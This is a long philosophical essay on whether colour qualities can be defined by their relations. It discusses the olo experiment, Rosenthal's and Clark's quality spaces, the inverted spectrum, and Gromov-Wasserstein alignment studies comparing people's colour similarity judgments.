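The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a new colour. Barbur and Mollon do not dispute that olo is more saturated than the colours we normally meet. Fong and colleagues, whose subjects called it "teal" or "green, a little blue", do not say that it has a new hue. Hume held that every distinguishable shade has its own simple idea, so by his standard olo would be new to anyone who had not seen it or seen its equal in an after-image. It would not be new by a stricter standard that requires a hue ordinary vision lacks.

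The researchers knew less in advance than Churchland claimed to know. Ren Ng, a co-author and subject, said they had predicted an unprecedented signal, but "we didn't know what the brain would do with it". They could calculate exactly where the signal would lie among possible cone signals, but this did not imply that the colour would look like an extreme teal. A signal outside the natural range might have looked like anything, or unremarkable. Churchland at least made a claim about the later stage, where the signals supposedly match how colours look.

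Even the subjects have not seen pure olo, the colour that would come from activating only M cones. Fong and colleagues estimate that the cones they targeted absorbed only a third of the light absorbed by all the cones, because the rest leaked into neighbouring cones. Pure olo is therefore still a missing shade for everyone, although the subjects are better placed than the rest of us to extrapolate to it.

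mivision's *Scientists discover new colour olo* (2025) quotes a comparison Ng offered for people who have not been in the apparatus. He asks us to imagine that we have seen only pale pink all our lives, until a colleague comes to the office in a shirt of the most intense pink we have ever seen, and people tell us it is a new colour called red. This describes olo fairly well, using only relations between colours. We know how big the step from pale pink to red is, and Ng invites us to take a similar step from ordinary teal. Someone with normal sight who tries this can probably get some way towards imagining olo. A person blind from birth could learn from the same comparison that olo is to teal roughly as red is to pink, but could not imagine any of the four colours.

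## Colours defined by what can be told apart

Ng explained olo by comparing it with three other colours, and Rosenthal thinks we can describe any mental quality in this way. We can easily say, for example, that red is closer to orange than to green, though we can say little about what red is like without mentioning another colour. Ned Block, a philosopher who thinks words can only point to such a quality, quotes Louis Armstrong's remark about jazz: "If you gotta ask, you ain't never gonna get to know." Rosenthal, however, sees no reason why an objective description should leave out comparisons between colours.

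Many colours are closer to orange than to green, so this fact alone does not single out red. To give each quality an exact place among the others, a full description needs a measure of how far apart two qualities are. Rosenthal measures this distance by what a perceiver can tell apart. He first builds a space of physical stimuli, such as coloured patches, then infers a matching space of mental qualities.

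### Counting the steps

Suppose a researcher puts two identical grey patches side by side and slowly lightens the one on the right. When an observer can just tell the patches apart, and would take them for the same if they were any closer in shade, they are one *just noticeable difference*, or JND, apart. Her answers will vary from trial to trial, so researchers count a difference as noticeable if she detects it on a fixed share of trials, sometimes half and sometimes more. A correct guess or an effect on some later response can count as detection, even if she does not report a difference.

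The researcher can then repeat the search from the lighter patch, and so on. He can also make the patches redder or more vivid. He gives each new patch a place in the space beside those it barely differs from. Eventually a change will produce a stimulus the observer cannot see, perhaps because the light is too dim or its wavelength too long, and that marks an edge of the space. Rosenthal thinks the procedure works equally well for pitch, smell, taste and pressure on the skin.

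The steps need not be physically equal. In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner proposed laws about how large a just noticeable difference is, but Rosenthal needs only that an observer can detect one. The results also apply to only one observer at a time, since people differ in what they can tell apart and the same person varies from day to day. Mapping colour vision this way would take far too long in practice. Rosenthal offers the procedure as an account of what fixes a quality's place, and leaves the actual mapping to quicker methods.

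An observer may be unable to tell patch 1 from patch 2, or patch 2 from patch 3, and yet easily tell patch 1 from patch 3. This seems to undermine the idea that matching patches share a quality. Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, uses such cases to help put colours in order. If patch 2 matches both of the others and they do not match each other, patch 2 belongs between them. Rosenthal allows for such cases by giving each set of indistinguishable stimuli a tiny region of the space rather than a point, so that neighbouring regions can overlap.

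### When a line is not enough

The number of steps between stimuli can also show how many dimensions the space needs. Take three grey patches, A, B and C, and count the steps along the shortest chain from one to another. Suppose the results are:

A to B = 3, B to C = 4, A to C = 7

Because 3 + 4 = 7, the patches fit on a line, with A at 0, B at 3 and C at 7. They might differ only in lightness.

Now replace C with a patch that is exactly as light as B but slightly red. Suppose it is still 4 steps from B but only 5 from A. If A is at 0 and B at 3, then C has to be at 7 or at −1 to be 4 steps from B, which would put it either 7 steps from A or 1. No position on the line gives 5. On a plane, B can go at (0, 0), A at (3, 0) and C at (0, 4), and the distance from A to C is

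√(3² + 4²) = 5

Nobody has asked the observer how many ways colours can vary, but her answers already show that one dimension is too few.

The calculation assumes that differences in lightness and redness combine according to Pythagoras' theorem. If they added up instead, A and C would be 7 steps apart, and the three patches would fit on a line even though they differ in two ways. Three stimuli can therefore be too few to reveal the shape of a space. A fourth patch, as light as A and as red as C, would show that a line is not enough, because it would be 4 steps from A, 3 from C and 7 from B, and no point on the line is at all three distances.

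The answer also depends on which stimuli the researcher chooses. Clark notes that three dimensions are enough for plain coloured lights in a laboratory, but such a space leaves out brown, which appears only against a brighter surround. Gloss, mist, shadow and transparency require further dimensions. A map of colour vision therefore always describes how certain things look under certain conditions.

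### From patches to mental qualities

So far the space contains only stimuli. Rosenthal extends it to mental qualities by arguing that a person could not tell two stimuli apart if both produced the same quality, because she would have no basis for distinguishing them. A map of everything she can distinguish by sight is therefore also a map of her visual qualities, and physically different lights that look exactly alike share a single place on it. A stimulus does not always produce the quality one would expect from its place. For example, people sometimes see a grey picture of a banana as slightly yellow. Rosenthal does not regard this as a problem, since he wants to list the qualities a person can have rather than predict which one will occur on a given occasion.

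Clark supports a similar inference by comparing the senses to a telephone exchange, which cannot connect six people if it has only four wires. If some stage between the eye and the response loses a difference, no later stage can reliably recover it. The physicist Thomas Young reasoned similarly in 1801. People can match any coloured light by mixing three others, and he inferred that the eye has at least three kinds of colour receptor, long before anyone could identify them.

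This argument shows that the inner states must be at least as varied as the stimuli a person can distinguish, but not that similar stimuli produce similar states. A person might tell red, orange and green apart by three different inner states even if the states for red and orange were no more alike than the states for red and green.

Rosenthal closes this gap by treating the similarity of two qualities as a matter of how many JNDs separate the stimuli they enable us to distinguish, and he thinks there is no other measure. This is reasonable for colours one JND apart, since people sometimes confuse them and the simplest explanation is that the qualities are alike. It is less obviously right for colours that nobody confuses. Someone who thinks she can simply see that orange is more like red than like green will regard the number of JNDs as evidence of the likeness, but not accept that the likeness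 consists in it.

### Clark's route through similarity

In Clark's version, similarity comes first and determines each quality's place. The usual technique for finding these places is *multidimensional scaling*. An observer looks at three samples at a time and says whether the first is more like the second or the third. A computer then assigns a point to each sample and moves the points until the distances agree with her answers as well as possible. If she says orange is more like red than like green, the orange point should end up closer to the red point than to the green one. If no arrangement on a line agrees well, the computer tries a plane, and then three dimensions. The observer never gives a number, but with enough samples her answers narrowly limit where the points can go.

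This takes far less time than finding every JND, and Rosenthal accepts it as a shortcut. But he does not think it can tell us what qualities are, because he believes it relies on introspective judgments about experience. Researchers can show someone the same patch twice, but they cannot ensure it produces the same quality both times. They also cannot check an introspective report against the quality itself. Their only other evidence is what the person can tell apart. Rosenthal cites experiments in which people found it harder to match the subjective look of colours than to match the coloured objects, and were slower and less accurate at it.

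He also doubts that judgments of similarity always have a clear meaning. Orange is plainly more like red than like green. But is red more like turquoise or forest green? Most people could answer if pressed, but it is hard to say what would make their answer correct.

That is a good objection to relying on similarity, but the complaint about introspection is partly unfair to Clark. Rosenthal quotes Clark's advice to describe the relations among qualities and "mention no stimuli" to show that he relies on introspection. In Clark's book, this advice is about how to define a colour word. When Clark discusses how to collect the evidence, he insists that people discriminate between stimuli, never between qualities. An observer who says which of two chips looks more like a third is also attending to the chips, and may not be thinking about her experience.

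The dispute over introspection has little to do with Nagel, because he and Rosenthal mean different things by "objective". Rosenthal calls a method objective if it gives reliable results whoever uses it. A method could meet that standard and still measure something that only humans understand, which would not be objective in Nagel's sense. To meet Nagel's standard, Rosenthal relies on Lee's argument that anyone can understand purely structural relations, whatever senses they have.

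Clark leaves stimuli out of his definitions because people differ in which stimulus looks a given colour to them. When asked to choose a chip that is pure green, neither yellowish nor bluish, each person reliably picks the same chip again, but not everyone picks the same one. Otto's choice may look bluish to Sally. They still agree that there is a pure green and that it lies between yellow and blue. So Clark defines orange roughly as a reddish yellow that is equally similar to red and to yellow, and more similar to either than to turquoise.

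Red, yellow and turquoise need definitions too, so Clark defines all the colours at once. He replaces every colour word with a variable, so the description begins something like "there are qualities x, y and z such that x is midway between y and z". Being orange means occupying one particular position in the complete pattern. A person blind from birth could understand the whole description.

Rosenthal defines a mental quality as the property that enables someone to tell a certain stimulus from others that are barely different. This means comparing a quality only with its nearest neighbours, so red need not be compared with turquoise, but the definition has to mention the stimulus. Otherwise it would fit almost any colour, since every colour away from the edge of the colour space has neighbours one step away on all sides.

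### Do the relations leave something out?

Critics object that no list of relations can capture a quality's intrinsic nature, meaning what it is in itself. Chalmers complained in 1996 that this kind of method does not explain the intrinsic nature of a colour experience. Rosenthal answers that many things are best understood through their relations, and that nobody has given a good reason why qualities should be different. Clark agrees with Chalmers that the method does not explain an intrinsic nature, because "There is no such nature to be explained."

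Clark supports this with an experiment that Hans Wallach published in 1948. Wallach projected a disc of light onto a screen and surrounded it with a ring whose brightness he could change separately. The brighter he made the ring, the darker the disc looked, although the disc's light stayed the same. Two discs could look the same grey even when one reflected up to ten times as much light as the other, as long as the ratio of disc brightness to ring brightness was the same for both. Similarly, a television screen is grey when the set is off, and it can show a black hat only by adding light elsewhere.

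So the grey depends on a relation, though it seems to belong to the disc alone. Clark compares it to the weight of a bag of groceries, which depends on the pull of the Earth but seems to belong to the bag.

Wallach's experiment shows that a relation between two amounts of light determines which grey we see, but it does not follow that the quality we see is itself a relation. An alarm might ring whenever one room is ten degrees warmer than another, but its sound is not a temperature difference.

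Clark also argues that if orange were an intrinsic property, its resemblance to red and yellow would be an accident, and the very same orange could have looked most like blue. He thinks the resemblance cannot be an accident. But intrinsic properties can have necessary resemblances. A three-foot stick has to be closer in length to a four-foot stick than to a nine-foot one, yet each stick seems to have its length independently of the others. Hume thought of colours in much this way. Clark is probably right that nothing could be orange without being somewhat like red, but a defender of intrinsic natures can agree.

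The two sides disagree about whether a creature could see just one colour. Berger and Brown, in *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, contrast Rosenthal's view with theories on which a perception represents red because it stands in the right relation to red things, such as detecting them. Those theories allow a creature to see only red, but Rosenthal's quality-space view does not, because the creature would have nothing to tell red apart from. Clark grants that we can conceive of someone who sees only one hue, but says this cannot happen, because on the opponent-process theory a person who could not see green could not see red either. Macpherson has doubts about the details of that theory, so it is risky to rest the argument on it.

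### From telling apart to what it is like

Another objection is that the account should not start from what people can tell apart. If they can tell stimuli apart unconsciously, as Rosenthal believes, a space built from those distinctions may describe everything about their perception except what it is like.

Rosenthal replies that we already describe what an experience is like by saying what we seem to perceive. For example, we might say that an after-image is like the yellow of a canary, or closer to that of a lemon. On his view, the subjective appearance of red consists in things seeming as they do when we see something red. Things can seem that way even when nothing red is there, as in a hallucination. Seeing something red involves distinguishing it from things of other colours, and the quality space describes how we do that. So he thinks it also describes how the appearances are ordered.

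He adds that an account of qualities could not start from how they appear and arrive at their role in perception, because we can learn nothing about red's causes or effects from how it appears to us. An account that starts from their role can still go on to cover appearances.

Rosenthal's account of appearances does identify each one in a way that anybody can understand. A blind person can follow the phrase "the way things seem when one sees a ripe tomato". But the phrase picks out an appearance without describing it, much as "the taste of Vegemite" picks out a taste. Rosenthal acknowledges that he takes for granted the notion of something appearing to someone, and that a complete theory would have to explain it. The objection is therefore right that the space alone does not explain why there is any appearance, but the space could still be a correct account of how one appearance differs from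 another.

Rosenthal also offers an explanation for why so many philosophers begin with appearances. Galileo held that the physical world is written in the language of mathematics. Colours as they appear to us do not seem mathematical, so people concluded that they must exist only in the mind, and then continued to think of them purely as appearances. Rosenthal thinks the first step was the mistake, because we ordinarily believe that tomatoes stay red when nobody is looking, and an unseen colour has no appearance. This may explain why philosophers begin with appearances, but a philosopher could agree that tomatoes are red in the dark and still think that appearances are the most important thing about experience.

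### Qualities nobody notices

In *Qualities and Consciousness*, Rosenthal gives more evidence that mental qualities can occur unconsciously. In one experiment, Liam Norman and colleagues flashed a coloured patch and hid it with a second, visible one. People did not see the first patch, but it affected how they processed the second when the two matched in surface colour. Rosenthal concludes that the unconscious perception and the conscious one shared a colour quality.

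Diana Raffman showed people adjacent colour patches that differed too little to notice. When they judged two patches to be the same, she asked them to adjust the colour of a disc to match. As the wavelengths of the patches increased, the disc settings followed, even though people had called the patches in each pair identical. They had evidently registered differences that they did not report. But they saw all the patches consciously, so the experiment suggests only that conscious experience has finer detail than people notice. The results also mean that a colour space built from people's reports will be coarser than one built from their matches. Rosenthal thinks the coarser space is closer to what seeing the colours is like for them.

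A sceptic could say that telling colours apart unconsciously involves only processing in the brain, not mental qualities. Rosenthal replies that if such processing is enough when we tell colours apart unconsciously, it should also be enough when we do so consciously, and then conscious qualities would do nothing. This does not follow, because we might do the same task in different ways at different times, as a man might walk home from habit on most days but need a map on others.

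Byrne doubts the evidence itself. People with blindsight deny seeing things they can identify, but they may have poor conscious vision that they are reluctant to call seeing. A hidden patch may speed up later processing in the brain without anyone having perceived its colour. Byrne concludes that the matter is unsettled, which seems fair.

If qualities can occur unconsciously, something must explain why some are conscious. On Rosenthal's *higher-order thought theory*, a mental state is conscious when its subject has a suitable thought that she is in that state. The thought must seem to her not to depend on inference, and she is usually unaware of having it. According to Rosenthal, the thought represents a quality by its place among others. He points out that people often cannot distinguish two very similar hues when they see one after the other, but can easily do so when they see both together,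 which makes comparison easier.

The thought can also be wrong. John Grimes changed pictures while people were moving their eyes, when almost no visual information gets through. In one case, 18 per cent of them missed a prominent change from green to red. Rosenthal believes that these people had a red quality but that what it was like for them was still green. Another possibility is that they began to see red without noticing the change, but Rosenthal finds this implausible. He reports that in a later version of the experiment, some people who missed a change said they could still see the original item.

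Berger and Brown take the theory to imply that a suitable thought is enough for an experience, even if the perception it is about does not exist. This makes Mary's ignorance harder to explain. If a thought about a place in colour space can produce an experience of red, why can't Mary, who knows all about that place, at least imagine red? A defender can say that she does not think she is *in* a state that occupies that place. This explains why she is not experiencing red, but it is less clear why she should be unable to imagine it.

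Rosenthal's account of quality spaces does not depend on his higher-order thought theory of consciousness, and he says one could combine it with a different theory. Byrne would drop both the higher-order thoughts and the mental qualities. He thinks Rosenthal is committed to "red" having two meanings, one for tomatoes and one for experiences. But we can say that an after-image is exactly the same shade of red as a tomato, and that sentence would sound odd if "red" changed its meaning halfway through. Rosenthal could reply that we have no words for mental qualities because they are hard to notice, but his theory of consciousness requires us to be aware of them all the time.

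Byrne suggests that a perception is conscious simply because it makes us aware of something like a tomato's colour. If he is right, people can still tell the same colours apart and the same colour space still describes them, but the space would map the colours we see rather than properties of our experiences.

### A hearer without the other colours

Rosenthal claims that comparison works even for somebody who has never experienced the quality. This is true of Hume's man, who knows the blues on either side of the missing shade. It is less clearly true of a woman who has seen yellow but never orange or red. She can learn that orange is somewhat like yellow and lies between yellow and red, but because she does not know what red looks like, she does not know in which direction orange differs from yellow. A person blind from birth learns only structural facts from the comparison.

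Rosenthal discusses a related problem about Mary after she leaves her black-and-white room. The first red thing she sees differs by far more than one JND from anything she has seen before, so it is unclear how JNDs can give the new colour a place relative to the greys she knows. He answers that one could make a series of patches running from grey to that red, each slightly more vivid than the last. Mary has not seen these patches, but her visual system would enable her to distinguish some of them, and these *potential* JNDs connect the red with the greys. A different series would lead to a green equally far from grey.

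This answer gives red a place in the theory, but it does not help Mary before she leaves her room. Even if she knew the length of both series and had seen the grey at the start of each, she could not imagine the colour at the end of either.

Clark says more explicitly that such a hearer, to use a colour word as other people do, must share their sense of which colours are alike and must have come across a sample. Humans lack the bat's sense of what resembles what. Mary has the same sense of which colours are alike as other people, but she has never been shown a sample.

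Clark compares Mary to someone in radio contact with a distant planet. The inhabitants use "lana" and "rana" for left and right, but nobody on Earth knows which is which. Asking for their words for "east" or "clockwise" only raises the same question. A traveller who landed there would need just one inhabitant to point to a hand and name it, and could then work out the other words. Clark thinks Mary likewise learns no strange new fact when someone shows her a red thing and tells her what it is.

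The comparison makes Mary's problem look easier than it is. The traveller can already tell left from right and only has to learn which foreign word means which. Mary has to connect her words with colours she has never experienced. Clark partly allows for this by saying that the sample gives her a new way of representing colours as well as a new skill.

A message could solve the traveller's problem. Physicists have known since 1957 that some radioactive decays distinguish left from right, so people on Earth could ask the inhabitants to do an experiment and say on which side the result appeared. Similarly, a description could tell Mary how to mix red paint, but she would have to look at the paint to learn what red looks like.

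Mary could still know, without looking, that red is the quality by which other people pick out ripe tomatoes. Rosenthal thinks this role determines which quality red is. If so, Mary and the blind hearer can both know which quality that is, even though neither can imagine it. But if another quality could play the same role in another person, as stories about inverted colours suppose, Mary and the hearer would know only the role red plays.

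## Inverted colours

Locke gives an early example in the *Essay*, where he supposes that a violet looks to one man the way a marigold looks to another, and vice versa. Both men call the violet blue and the marigold yellow, and both can pick out either flower. Locke thought nobody could ever discover such a difference, though he guessed that things mostly look much the same to everyone.

In the usual modern version of what philosophers call the *inverted spectrum*, two people, Ines and Paul, can tell the same colours apart, agree about which ones are alike and use colour words in the same way. But ripe tomatoes look to Paul the way grass looks to Ines, and grass looks to him the way tomatoes look to her. If such a pair is possible, a colour's place in the structure of colours does not determine how it looks, so a description of that structure cannot tell anyone what red looks like.

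Asking Ines and Paul to name colours would reveal nothing. In a University of Tokyo press release, the consciousness researcher Masafumi Oizumi says we need to separate people's experience of colours from labels such as "red" and "green". Asking about similarity seems more promising, because two people might agree on every name and still disagree about which colours are alike.

### Exchanges that keep every distance

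These comparisons would reveal that Paul's colours were swapped, unless the swap preserved every relation among them. Mathematicians call such a swap a *symmetry*.

Imagine twelve hues equally spaced around a circle and numbered from 0 to 11, like the hours on a clock. The distance between two hues is the number of steps from one to the other by the shorter way round:

d(i, j) = the smaller of |i − j| and 12 − |i − j|

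On a circle of twelve hues numbered 0 to 11, hue 1 and hue 11 are 2 steps apart. We can exchange the hues without changing any distance by rotating the circle k steps, which sends hue i to i + k, or by reflecting it, which sends hue i to k − i. In both cases, counting starts again at 0 after 11. There are twelve rotations and twelve reflections, one for each value of k.

No other exchange works. Hue 0 can go to any of twelve places. Hue 1 has to stay next to it, which leaves two places. Hue 2 has to stay next to hue 1, and hue 0 already occupies the place on the other side, so only one place is left for hue 2, and likewise for each hue after it. That makes 12 × 2 = 24 exchanges. One of them, the rotation by 0 steps, moves nothing, so Paul's hues could differ from Ines's in 23 ways without affecting any comparison.

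If hue 0 is moved a fifth of a step towards hue 1, it is 0.8 steps from hue 1 and 1.2 steps from hue 11, and no other pair of hues is at either distance. Hue 0 belongs to both of these pairs, so any exchange that preserves the distances must leave it in place. No two of the other hues are the same distance from hue 0, so they must all stay in place too. The shift therefore rules out all 23 exchanges.

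However, it has not made them easy to detect. None would change any distance by more than 0.4 of a step, so if people's answers vary by more than that from day to day, telling Paul from Ines could take a great many trials.

Symmetries also limit what researchers can learn from a map of possible experiences. Kleiner hopes that researchers will be able to use such a map and a brief report to work out a great deal about someone's experience, much as a walker can find her position from the angles between three landmarks. But if the map is symmetrical and the landmarks have no names, the same angles will fit more than one position.

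### How uneven are human colours?

The philosopher C. L. Hardin argued against the inverted spectrum in *Color for Philosophers* (1988) on the grounds that the colours humans see are not evenly spaced. People can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, so someone who saw greens and yellows in place of reds and blues would distinguish fewer purples than other people do. Yellow also changes more than blue when it darkens, since dark yellow looks brown, which most people regard as a different colour, while dark blue still looks blue.

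In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer looked for colour exchanges that might go undetected despite such facts. Reversing the rainbow would be detectable, because it would put blue roughly where orange was. Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, but some blues do not look like a mixture of anything, so someone with a reversed rainbow would disagree with the rest of us about which colours look mixed.

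Palmer thought three other exchanges might work. The first swaps red with green. The second swaps blue with yellow and black with white, because the most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark. The third makes all of these swaps. Whether any of them would go unnoticed depends on which colour categories matter. English has an everyday word, orange, for reddish yellow but none for greenish yellow, and the red-green swap exchanges the two. Paul will group colours oddly if orange is a distinct category in experience itself, but if it is only a category in our vocabulary, he will have learned to use the word like everyone else.

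Palmer concluded that behaviour can show at most that the relations among one person's experiences match those among another's, a limit he called the isomorphism constraint. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), a reply to Palmer, finds this limit plausible but adds that colour experience also depends on relations to things outside the colour space. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, similarly propose comparing colours with sounds and other experiences, because an experience is easier to single out if we know more of its relations to others.

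Locke's blind man said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. If the resemblance comes from how scarlet looks, Paul should find that bright grass resembles the sound of a trumpet, and a researcher could detect his inversion. But if people make the comparison because they have seen trumpeters in red uniforms, Paul will make it about scarlet too. Relations outside the colour space therefore help only if they depend on how the colour looks, and it is often hard to know whether they do.

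This evidence makes it unlikely that human colour space has any exact symmetry. But other creatures might have evenly spaced colours, and it would be odd if structure could pick out a quality only in creatures whose colours happen to be unevenly spaced.

### Folding the space over

Rosenthal's reply also covers symmetrical spaces. If a space has no axis of symmetry, he argues, any inversion would distort its relations, and we could detect the distortion because those relations reflect what people can tell apart. If the space has an axis, the relations are the same on both sides, and he infers that the space represents the qualities on the two sides as identical too. One side would then be redundant, and the space would "in effect fold over on itself".

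Folding the circle of twelve hues along the axis through hues 0 and 6 puts 1 on top of 11, 2 on 10, 3 on 9, 4 on 8 and 5 on 7, which leaves a line of seven places. Someone who can distinguish twelve hues would then have only seven hue qualities, and hues 3 and 9 would share one. But these two hues are 6 steps apart, the greatest distance on the circle, and she can easily tell them apart. The fold therefore contradicts Rosenthal's own premise that stimuli a person can tell apart produce different qualities.

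The problem gets worse because the circle has eleven other axes, and folding it along some of them puts neighbouring hues on top of each other. If she folded it along every axis, she would be left with a single hue.

The mistake is to treat things with matching relations as one thing. Hues 3 and 9 have matching relations, since each has two neighbours, one opposite hue and so on. But hue 9 is 6 steps from hue 3, while hue 3 is 0 steps from itself, so they are different hues. Similarly, a plain stick has two distinct ends even though their relations match.

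Rosenthal could retreat to the weaker claim that hues 3 and 9 differ for any one person, but that there is no further fact about which of Paul's hues is the same as Ines's hue 3. This is consistent with people being able to tell the hues apart, but it is also what a full structuralist believes, so he would need an argument for it. Harrison (1999) tries to provide one in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*. He argues that nobody can coherently specify two different sets of experiences with the same relations, and that such a pair is therefore not logically possible.

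But such a pair seems easy to specify if we start with one person. Suppose Ines has a symmetrical colour space and wakes up to find that tomatoes look the way grass looked yesterday, and that every other colour has shifted to match. She can still tell the same colours apart and finds the same ones alike, but she notices the change as soon as she opens her eyes. Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1982 that if one person's colours can change like this, two people's colours can differ in the same way. Paul, for example, may have been born with the colours that Ines woke up to.

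Harrison might answer that memory connects Ines's experiences on the two days, whereas nothing connects hers to Paul's. That is true, but memory seems to be only how she notices the difference. If she had also lost her memory overnight, tomatoes would presumably still look different from how they looked the day before.

Rosenthal's better reply is to drop the fold and rely on his definition of the quality of red as whatever enables people to pick out red things. On that definition, Ines and Paul have the same quality when they look at a tomato, however symmetrical their colours are. He thinks people believe in undetectable inversions only because they identify qualities by how those qualities appear and ignore the role they play in perception.

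This rules out the inversion, but the overnight change makes it hard to accept. Rosenthal can say that tomatoes now give Ines the wrong quality, just as a grey picture of a banana can give people the quality of yellow. But if she lived like this for forty years and came to rely completely on her new colours, the quality that tomatoes give her would have the role of red. Rosenthal would then have to say that it had become the quality of red at some point, even if she had noticed no change since the first night.

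### Newman's objection

A purely structural description faces a more basic problem. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would be almost no knowledge. If we know only that *some* relation arranges a collection of things in a certain way, we know little more than how many things there are.

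To see why, we can number a dozen eggs from 0 to 11 and call two eggs "adjacent" if their numbers are next to each other, counting 11 as next to 0. This relation arranges the eggs in a circle, just like the twelve hues, even if the eggs are all in one bowl. We can do the same with any twelve things. So if we know only that some relation arranges Ines's hues in a circle, we know nothing about them except that there are twelve. Another relation arranges the same hues in a line. Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that he had been wrong.

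*What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* describes a similar problem in recent research on consciousness. A *topology*, one kind of mathematical structure, is a collection of subsets that obeys certain rules. For any set of colour qualities, we could choose every subset, or we could split the colours into two groups however we liked and choose only those groups, the whole set and the empty set. Both choices obey the rules, but they are incompatible, and we could make either without knowing anything about colour experience.

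The paper proposes that a structure belongs to experience only if some aspect of experience corresponds to it, meaning that this aspect changes when, and only when, a change in experience fails to preserve the structure. The arbitrary split fails this test unless the colours in each group share something that we experience.

Defenders of quality spaces can answer Newman in a similar way by saying which relation they mean. They claim that the hues form a circle when arranged by similarity, or by how easily people can tell them apart, and not merely that some relation arranges them that way. This claim could turn out to be false, because we can't choose whether an observer will confuse orange with red the way we can choose how to number eggs.

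This answer works, but the description is then no longer purely structural, because the hearer has to understand the relation it names. That is not much of an obstacle for discriminability, since a person blind from birth can tell sounds apart and so knows what it is to tell things apart. Likeness is a little harder, since she would have to assume that colours resemble one another in the same sense as sounds do. However well she understands likeness, the twelve hues can still be exchanged in 24 ways, so she cannot tell from the description which hue is which.

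### Matching colours without labels

Researchers who compare two people's colour spaces usually assume that one person's experience of a red chip corresponds to the other's. They then check whether chips that are far apart for one person are also far apart for the other. But the possibility of an inverted spectrum calls that initial assumption into question. Kawakita and colleagues instead use a computer to work out which colours correspond from only the distances within each colour space, a method they call *unsupervised alignment*.

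Suppose Ines sees three colours, a, b and c, and the distances between them are

ab = 3, bc = 4, ac = 5

Paul sees x, y and z, with distances

xy = 5, yz = 3, xz = 4

Ines's closest pair is ab and Paul's is yz, so these pairs must match. Their most distant pairs, ac and xy, must match too. Since a is in both of Ines's pairs and y is in both of Paul's, a matches y. Then b matches z, and c matches x. The researchers check whether a and y were the same chip only after they have finished the matching.

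Real judgments are noisy, so an exact match is too much to hope for. The method that Kawakita and colleagues use, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, gives every possible pairing a weight. The weight Γ_ik can be read as the probability that colour i on one side corresponds to colour k on the other. If D_ij is the distance between colours i and j on the first side, and D′_kl the distance between k and l on the second, the computer looks for the weights that minimise

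Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

where the sum runs over every choice of i, j, k and l. The total goes up when two colours are close together on one side and their partners are far apart on the other. The formula contains no distance between one of Ines's colours and one of Paul's, which is just as well, because nobody can measure one. The search can also get stuck on a mediocre match, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 200 times for each comparison and kept the match with the smallest mismatch in distances.

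They collected judgments online about 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour-blind, most of whom probably had trouble with red and green. They checked these reports with a version of the Ishihara test, in which people look for figures among coloured dots. People rated each pair of colours from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different), according to *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), which uses the same data.

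Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, which included each colour paired with itself, so Kawakita and colleagues pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time and matched one group's colours with another's. Each comparison used twenty random pairs of groups. The table gives the average percentage of colours whose true match was the computer's first choice, or among its first three or five.

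| Groups compared | First choice | First three | First five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical with typical | 51 | 83 | 94 |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57 | 87 | 95 |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| Chance | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.4 |

Colour-blind groups matched one another at least as well as typical groups did, so careless answers do not explain why colour-blind groups failed to match typical ones. They probably failed to match because reds and greens look much more alike to colour-blind people than to everyone else. Even when *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment* pooled all the participants of each kind, only 7 of the 93 colours matched correctly.

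The usual method might have missed this difference. In one of the mixed comparisons, the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.66, which looks like fair agreement, but the computer matched only one colour correctly. In simulations where the correlation was always about 0.7, the matches ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

Good matches between typical groups are limited evidence that individuals match, because two large random samples from the same population should have similar averages even if the people in them differ a lot. Zimnicki and Rogers found that people do differ. They had people compare 58 colours, three at a time, and built a separate colour space for each person. Each space predicted that person's remaining answers better than other people's spaces did. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from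 each, and they plan to collect enough to try.

People might also rate colours by what they know about colour words instead of how the colours look, as Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes some evidence against this. Yusuke Moriguchi and his colleagues found that children and adults judge colours in largely the same way, with slight differences for certain combinations, even though children's understanding of colour names changes a great deal as they grow up. The researchers say they still need to test more colours and children from more cultures.

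### From the same structure to the same quality

Suppose Ines and Paul each provide thousands of ratings, and the computer finds exactly one perfect match, which pairs every chip with itself. Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. Some would go further and conclude that colours look the same to Ines and Paul. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, quotes the *New Scientist* as calling the research "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same colour experiences.

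They are right to be careful, because two people's colours can match perfectly even if one person's are inverted. If the researchers use only three chips from the earlier circle of twelve evenly spaced hues, Ines might see them as hues 0, 3 and 7. Paul's hues are a reflection of hers, so he sees the same chips as 0, 9 and 5. The distances are 3, 4 and 5 for both of them, so the computer will correctly pair each chip with itself, even though two of the three look different to Paul than to Ines. The match is unique only because the researchers chose an uneven set of chips, and the full circle is still symmetrical. Ninety-three chips are far better than three, but a unique match between them still does not prove that the whole space of colours has no symmetry.

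Paul's colour experiences might be related to one another just as Ines's are, yet have different qualities that she has never experienced. No similarity judgment could reveal this. Inferring the same qualities from the same structure assumes that relations characterise a quality completely, so the match cannot be evidence for that assumption. Allen adds that language models can produce similar patterns of judgments, and that this does not show they have colour experiences.

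Inferring different qualities from different structures is also risky. Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that if two people's structures do not match exactly, their experiences must differ. Allen points out that a single difference changes relations throughout a structure. So if a quality depends on its relations to all the others, and Ines and Paul differ over one shade of turquoise, their experiences of red must differ too. Given what Zimnicki and Rogers found, hardly any two people would then share a colour quality.

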